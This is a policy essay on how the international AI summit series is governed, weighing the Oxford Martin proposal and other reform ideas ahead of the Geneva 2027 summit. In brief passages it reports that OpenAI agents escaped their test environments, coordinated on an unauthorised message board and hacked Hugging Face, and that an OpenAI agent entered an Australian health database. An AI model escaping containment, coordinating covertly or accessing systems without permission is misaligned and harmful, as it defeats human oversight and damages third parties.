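A fixed hosting rotation like the G7's is predictable, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready. Bidding, as for the UN climate conferences, shows that a government is committed and can pay, but it favours rich countries and can cause resentment. Rotating among regions spreads the work, but regions differ in what they can manage. Joint hosting, as at Seoul, spreads the cost but can end in deadlock. The Oxford Martin proposal combines bidding with regional rotation. Core members would bid when their region's turn came, and the core group would vote on the host two years ahead.

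Leaving the secretariat's work to the host and a few helpers is cheap and flexible, but records get lost. An independent office would give the most continuity and could track commitments, but it would need funding and long negotiations, and some governments might not trust it. China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD, an obvious home for such an office. The Oxford Martin proposal is for a small team that would stay on from one summit to the next and work with staff appointed by each host. The team could grow later if the series did. The authors point out that this reverses the usual order, in which countries found an organisation by treaty and its secretariat then convenes the summits.

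According to the Oxford Martin proposal, admitting every country would be the most legitimate option but would probably produce weak agreements. A fixed membership would allow more focused talks but would look like a rich countries' club. For the core track, the proposal suggests criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts and regulation. It tentatively names 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

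**Agenda.** When each host sets the agenda alone, responsibility for it is clear, but topics can change completely from one summit to the next. Parallel workstreams, as in Paris, involve more participants but are hard to coordinate. The Oxford Martin proposal favours a model from the European Union, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. That period would have suited three summits held every six months, but three annual summits take longer, which is presumably why the proposal calls for a multi-year roadmap. A steering committee of core members would set the core track's agenda, and the host would set the wider track's.

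The Oxford Martin paper treats a summit every six months as the existing practice and says that pace is hard to sustain without a secretariat. Annual summits would leave time to prepare but could be too slow to keep up with AI. The paper therefore proposes adding an interim meeting where the core group would review technical progress, discuss an interim scientific report and check on earlier promises. One drawback it lists is the risk of a "two-tiered system."

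The Oxford Martin proposal's sixth recommendation is to keep up regular contact with the UN, for legitimacy, and with the international network of AI safety institutes, for technical knowledge. This could be as simple as aligning schedules and sharing information. The proposal warns against relying too heavily on the network, because China is not a member and could feel excluded.

Under the proposed timetable, governments would name hosts for the next three summits and begin to set up the secretariat in the first six months. By the end of the first year, they would have agreed the rules on participation, handover procedures and regular contact with the UN. After that, they would review how the arrangements were working.

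### Switzerland and the UAE under the proposed rules

The core group would have had to choose the host of a June 2027 summit by June 2025, twenty-four months ahead. Switzerland came forward that month, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), but the decision came only in February 2026, sixteen months before the summit. According to the Swiss ministries, the decision was India's to make.

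Switzerland could not have bid under the proposed rules because it is not on the list of 16. This is awkward, since the proposal also recommends favouring neutral venues so that the major AI powers will come. All six European countries on the list belong to NATO. The list is tentative, and Switzerland could argue that it qualifies on expertise, as its technical universities have trained their own language model. Even so, the rule needs another look because it would probably have excluded Geneva.

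The UAE fits much better. It is on the list, and the announcement came roughly two years before its summit, depending on the date in 2028. It will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India likewise co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting its own. Velasco and colleagues didn't recommend joint hosting, but having the next host co-chair is an easy way to pass on experience.

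Rotating the summit by region would raise a different problem. The hosts to date and the next two have alternated between Europe and Asia, though no rule requires it. The Oxford Martin proposal mentions Africa as a region that might take a turn, but it would let only core members bid. Its list of core members includes no African or Latin American countries, so no African country could bid when Africa's turn came.

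### The growing gaps between summits

The Seoul summit took place about seven months after Bletchley Park, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi twelve months after Paris. Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi. The average gap is about eleven months, close to the annual rhythm that Velasco and colleagues advised, but the gaps are growing and the latest is longer than a year.

The latest gap is largely because of the host's budget. UVEK and EDA wanted to hold the summit next to AI for Good, a yearly conference in Geneva run by the UN's telecommunications agency, because sharing its visitors and programme would save money. They expected that conference to run from 21 to 25 June 2027, and the summit is now scheduled for 21 and 22 June.

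A sixteen-month gap between summits would matter less if the core group met in between. For example, the US government suspended an Anthropic model in June 2026, four months after Delhi and a year before Geneva. Countries that depend on American models had an obvious interest in discussing the suspension. An interim meeting would have let at least some of them do so, though those outside the core group would still have had to wait until Geneva.

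### What would hold a host to the core track

Under the proposal, hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", which is a major weakness. If the rules had applied at Delhi, the steering committee would have put frontier risk on the core track's agenda and ministers would have spent an afternoon on it, but India could still have published the same declaration, which made no reference to risk.

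The Oxford Martin proposal includes no penalty for a host that drops items from the core group's agenda. The core group could favour bidders who promised to take its agenda seriously, but it would vote two years ahead, and a government can change in that time. A permanent team could publish a record of what each host had dropped, which would be embarrassing but not binding. The core group might do better to issue its own statements, as the smaller group at Bletchley Park did on safety testing, separately from the declaration. A host could still leave a subject out of the main text, but it couldn't stop the others from agreeing a statement on it.

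Taking away the host's final say would fix this problem but might leave the series short of hosts. Britain was willing to spend 43 million francs on a summit it controlled. A government asked to pay for a summit with someone else's agenda would probably spend less or not volunteer to host.

The committee might not want a strong text on frontier risk either. Its members would include China and the United States, which rejects global governance of AI. The Oxford Martin proposal doesn't explain how the committee would decide when members disagreed. It acknowledges that sustained political will matters more than any particular design, which seems right. Better rules could have kept the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds on the Paris agenda, but they could not have made governments agree on the thresholds.

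### Who would accept the wider track

Thirteen of the countries that took part at Bletchley Park are missing from the list of 16, among them Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland. They could attend the wider track if the host or the steering committee nominated them, but they could not vote on hosts, bid to host or sit on the committee. The core track would issue the main political declaration without them. Kenya would be excluded from that track even though, according to the paper, it belongs to the network of safety institutes that is supposed to supply the track with technical knowledge.

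Countries accepted smaller inner groups at Bletchley Park and Seoul, where a few governments met separately from the rest. But the larger group also discussed frontier risk and endorsed its own text on it, so no country was excluded from the subject. The Oxford Martin design would separate countries by topic as well as by seniority. A government outside the inner group would be placed in the track about opportunities, even if its hospitals were exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

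The Oxford Martin proposal argues that countries with fewer resources already take part in other global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. This is true, and the UN's first Global Dialogue in July 2026 was open to all 193 member states. But the argument is unlikely to satisfy governments that want more influence in the forums AI companies attend. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026), a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for "equitable inclusion of Global South stakeholders" across the different processes. That is hard to reconcile with a core group that has no African or Latin American members.

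The wider track would probably appeal most to governments that come for investment and access to technology and have few officials working on frontier risk. Governments just outside the core track would have the most reason to object. Letting any government endorse what the core track agrees would help and have few drawbacks. New Zealand endorsed the Bletchley Declaration a year after it was issued.

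### What governments had adopted by late 2026

| Recommendation | Adopted? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI as the core focus | No | Each host still sets the agenda |
| Two tracks | No | The series has no formal core group |
| Core group picks hosts two years ahead | Partly | Hosts are known up to 2028, but no core group chose them |
| Small team that stays on between summits | No | Each host builds its own |
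| Troika | Informally | Hosts cooperate without written rules |
| Multi-year roadmap | No | Geneva's priorities come from the Swiss government |
| Annual summits | Roughly | The next gap is sixteen months |
| Interim meetings of the core group | No | The authors are still asking for them |
| Regular contact with the UN | Partly | Geneva coincides with a UN agency's conference |
| Regular contact with the safety institutes | No sign of it | Swiss announcements do not mention their network |

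In their July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and they again argued for two tracks. The first item on their timetable was met six months late, after Delhi, when governments knew the hosts of all three summits following Paris. The paper probably did not cause this. Switzerland had expressed interest in hosting long before the paper was published, and each host so far has had its own reasons to volunteer.

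The paper may also have had little influence on the troika, since the Swiss ministries described it in June 2025 as a custom that had developed among the hosts. The custom is loose. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that in May 2026, three months after the announcement in New Delhi, Swiss officials told a workshop that the UAE and Japan had "expressed interest" in hosting future summits.

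At the same workshop, the officials said they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's work, but they have not yet published a plan. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Rösti announced the Geneva dates at the UN dialogue in July. The dialogue's next session is in New York, a month before the summit. Fabiola Gianotti now coordinates the preparations as a delegate of the Swiss government, but only for this summit.

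## Other proposals for the series

The Oxford Martin proposal would keep advanced AI and wider public benefits on separate tracks within one series. Other authors variously want the summits to check whether old promises were kept, leave safety to others, build on the Delhi agenda, listen to different people or hand the main work to the UN. Most wrote with a particular summit in mind, so what they would ask of the next host is fairly clear.

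### Checking old promises

Dennis, Clifford and colleagues set three tests for the Paris summit in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in January 2025. They worried that early momentum alone would not sustain the series, and that it would lose credibility if nobody followed up on companies' and governments' promises. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the essay, also worked on the Oxford Martin proposal.

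| Test | What happened at Paris |
|---|---|
| Secure the future of the series, with a regular schedule, a focused agenda and a clearer way to choose hosts | The series continued, but governments adopted none of these rules |
| Keep senior people from the United States and China involved | The US vice president came, but the United States refused to endorse the statement; China endorsed it |
| Report progress on earlier promises and set new targets | Most companies' safety frameworks were missing or fell short, and the statement set no targets for advanced AI |

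The third test covered the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. Dennis and colleagues wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and governments to promise to continue the report. They thought securing existing promises might matter more than adding stronger ones, because asking for too much during a change of US president could drive participants away. But the French hosts gave these subjects little attention. According to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on the frameworks in hotels around Paris, and discussion of the scientific report took place in a back room.

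Delhi did better than Paris on the second test, since the United States and China both endorsed its declaration, but it failed the third. The two tests conflict because it is easier to keep both countries involved when the text requires little of anyone.

Switzerland could easily check old promises by holding a session where every company that signed at Seoul reports on its framework, and publishing the results. This needs no new international body, so the US rejection of global AI governance is hardly an obstacle. Other parts of the GovAI essay fit Geneva less well. Dennis and colleagues suggested that a leading AI state and another country host each summit together, and thought a gap of six to nine months between summits might make sense. Switzerland's co-chair is the UAE, and the gap before Geneva is sixteen months.

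The best objection is that publicity is a weak sanction. Several companies have already weakened their pledges in public, and a session in Geneva might only put that on record. Still, the session would require so few resources that even a small benefit would justify it.

### Taking safety out of the summits

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the RUSI commentary after attending the Paris summit, also wanted governments to continue the work begun at Bletchley Park, but outside the summits. He argued that trying to steer the Delhi summit back to Bletchley's goals "would be a mistake". In his view, mixing extreme risks with faster AI development, inclusion and present-day harms would confuse separate issues, set their supporters against each other and weaken the results for all of them.

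He proposed separate channels for safety and security. The British and American institutes would test advanced models before release and help companies improve their frameworks, and allied countries would join later. Cooperation with China could start with threats from criminals and other non-state groups. China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than such groups do, so each would gain from stopping them. Countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could mediate.

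Later events support part of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that a major security incident might push AI risk up the agenda. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the incident and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The deal is close to what he had in mind, though it did not come out of a summit.

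His argument about watered-down results looks weaker. The Delhi declaration left out frontier risk but was still vague about access and development, so mixing subjects can't be the only reason summit texts are weak.

Switzerland would have almost nothing to do under the proposal, except perhaps act as a go-between. The main disadvantage would be to countries outside the channels. If the British and American governments found that a model could attack hospital software, Kenya's health ministry would need to know too, but a small group of allies would have no obligation to tell it. Governments would also lose an opportunity to get public promises from companies, which was the Seoul summit's greatest success.

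### Adding safety to the Delhi agenda

Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India, in the April 2026 collection by Singh and colleagues, accepts the move from "AI safety" to "secure and trusted AI" and advises Switzerland to make the new term more concrete. He suggests that the hosts first try to establish what security and trustworthiness mean for everyone, agree on matching norms, and find out whether countries could build the capacity to comply with them. He also suggests that they open discussions on a CERN-like institution to audit AI models independently.

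Testing advanced models takes so much money and computing power that mostly large technology companies and a few government institutes do it. Developing countries and start-ups have to take the results on trust. The shared institution he proposes could test a model scientifically and also check how it performs in a particular country.

Setting up such an institution would take Switzerland much more work than holding a session on past promises. Switzerland would have to find founding members and money, and persuade companies to cooperate. Fabiola Gianotti would at least know from her work at CERN what this involves.

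Unlike CERN, whose physicists run their own machines, an AI auditor would depend on companies to let it examine their systems. After suspending an Anthropic model in June 2026, the US government might not want a foreign body to test similar models for dangerous abilities. Bharadwaj himself sees little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog like the ones for nuclear energy and chemical weapons. An auditor that checked only whether products work in local languages would meet less resistance, but it would do little about the risks that worried governments at Bletchley Park.

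A more modest proposal is the Delhi working group's AI Safety Commons, a shared store of testing tools for the Global South. It needs no special access, at least for models that anyone can download or use online. But someone would have to maintain it after the summit, and the series has no office to do that.

### Changing who is heard

Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo, writing for Brookings in April 2026, objected more to who controlled the discussion at Delhi than to its subjects. They praised the summit for being open to people without an invitation. But on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended, the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

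They call the result corporate capture, meaning that companies get to define the words everyone else uses. For instance, a government that builds its public services on a closed system it can't inspect may call this "AI sovereignty", although one company still controls the model, the price and the safeguards. Nobody challenges the description because no critics are present.

Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to have a say in the programme and the important talks at Geneva to be open. They also ask for dates that suit people from different regions and support for those who would struggle to get visas or pay for their stay. The June dates avoid both holidays that clashed with the Delhi summit. The neighbouring AI for Good conference may be less helpful, since almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies.

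GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) offers a more detailed plan for the preparations. The two Swiss organisations analysed 52 written submissions and held a roundtable with 42 participants on 1 April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate. The organisations recommended holding events across Switzerland that feed into a few working groups, and explaining publicly how the hosts set the agenda and choose participants. They also recommended that people from the Global South help design the work from the start. Some respondents suggested fast-track visas and payments for participants from poorer countries.

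The plan would also have Switzerland set up, before the summit, a way to track results, which would address one of the main weaknesses of the series. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, training materials and *sandboxes*, where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

Alanoca and Okolo want to reduce corporate influence, while GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace recommend treating industry as a "design partner". Staff from Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker NVIDIA took part in their roundtable. Most of the other participants came from Swiss institutions, and the recommendations reflect this. They include more computing power for regulated Swiss industries and more investment in AI. The five priority areas cover human rights and the military use of AI, but not loss of control over advanced systems.

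Open preparations therefore do not guarantee that frontier risk gets a place on the agenda. They may make it less likely if most of the people consulted work on adoption. The other difficulty is that the summits need the companies to take part. Only OpenAI can promise to hold back an OpenAI model, and its executives may be less willing to attend if they have little say. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies speak about their own commitments but give them no special role in drafting the rest.

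Switzerland has adopted some of this. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications promises pre-summit consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and the government has ruled out letting sponsors influence the official agenda. It has not promised civil society a role in setting that agenda.

### Giving the main work to the UN

Konstantinos Komaitis of DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, wrote in March 2026 that summits "are not governance in themselves" but can prompt it. He wanted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to turn the Delhi summit's principles into shared norms with measurable indicators, and to decide whether those norms should be voluntary, binding or a mix. The UN resolution that set up the dialogue also created an international scientific panel on AI, which he thought could examine the risks that Delhi had avoided.

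Komaitis is concerned that the summits and the UN work in parallel and may ignore each other. The Delhi declaration mentions neither the panel nor the dialogue, although governments had created both before the summit. The next host would therefore have to take the UN's work into account in its declaration and refer unfinished business to the UN. Switzerland is well placed to do so, since the second dialogue will take place in New York a month before the Geneva summit.

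At Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency would need a treaty or similar agreement, and its inspectors would need access to companies' models or data centres. A summit host could start talks on the agreement but probably could not finish them in two days.

The US government's position is the most serious obstacle to either plan. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Most of the leading AI companies are American, so norms that the United States rejected would have little effect on them. Dennis and colleagues also thought that the UN was good at bringing China and other countries together but poorly suited to working out detailed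 technical agreements between major powers.

Washington does not seem to oppose all cooperation, since it made the deal with China on AI incidents. Its objection applies most strongly to an agency with inspection powers. Washington might still accept sharing information or testing methods through the UN.

### What the UN did in 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2026) noted that it took place in the same week as two other UN-linked meetings, AI for Good and the WSIS Forum on the information society. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for some forty countries, called for AI governance rooted in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Many of these risks don't depend on the most advanced AI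 systems.

The UN General Assembly in September dealt with advanced AI more directly. In the general debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported that leaders were pushing for common safety standards for frontier models and ways to verify them, and that Finland and Norway were leading an initiative for closer cooperation. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, responded by asking that the concerns of the Global South not be sidelined, much as India had at its own summit.

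On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it was making dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to get. Nineteen months earlier, France had hosted the Paris summit and issued a statement that mentioned none of these risks. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

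These meetings weaken the claim that only the summits deal with advanced AI. GovAI argued in January 2025 that no other international forum dealt exclusively with the safety of advanced AI. The summits dropped that exclusive focus the following month, and the Security Council has now discussed loss of control more directly than the Paris or Delhi declarations did. The UN's scientific panel has also begun to cover frontier risk, and it published the account of how OpenAI's agents escaped.

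But the UN has not replaced the summits. The September speeches were not agreements. The Security Council has only fifteen members, and the United States can veto any binding decision. AI companies are not members of any UN body, but at the Seoul summit they met with governments and made their own commitments. The summits' remaining advantage is that they can bring these companies together with the US and Chinese governments, but this matters little if the host doesn't use the meeting to discuss advanced AI.

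### The calls for a slowdown and the plans for Geneva

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation lists such calls as part of the background to the Security Council meeting.

The other proposals have not visibly changed the official plans for Geneva. The Swiss government chose the summit's theme and two priorities in August, and the theme had not changed by late November. Rösti had said in July that international AI governance was welcome if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The priorities leave some room for advanced AI. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the second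 priority as covering the trustworthy development of AI as well as its use.

Pressure for a change has come from the Swiss parliament. In *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, Schurter (2026) reported on 2 October that members of all parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Thirty members of the two chambers also formed a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

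Linda De Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues in parliament proposed using the summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from the most capable AI. The government rejected their motion in November, although it shared some of the concern, Inside IT reported in *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). But it recommends accepting a motion from all the parliamentary groups for a more ambitious summit, according to Andrey (2026) in *Parldigi direkt*.

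Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs that motion, wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's national institute for testing cybersecurity could do for AI what the country's Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. Judging by its two answers, the government seems willing to discuss extreme risks at the summit but not to open treaty negotiations there.

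It is unclear how much the calls for a slowdown influenced the motions. Both came in the same season, but Andrey cites how fast AI is improving and asks for rules and testing, not a slower pace. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July could have alarmed members of parliament just as much. The motion is now the most likely way for frontier risk to return to the summit agenda. It binds the government only if both chambers adopt it, though a government that supports it could start acting on it sooner.
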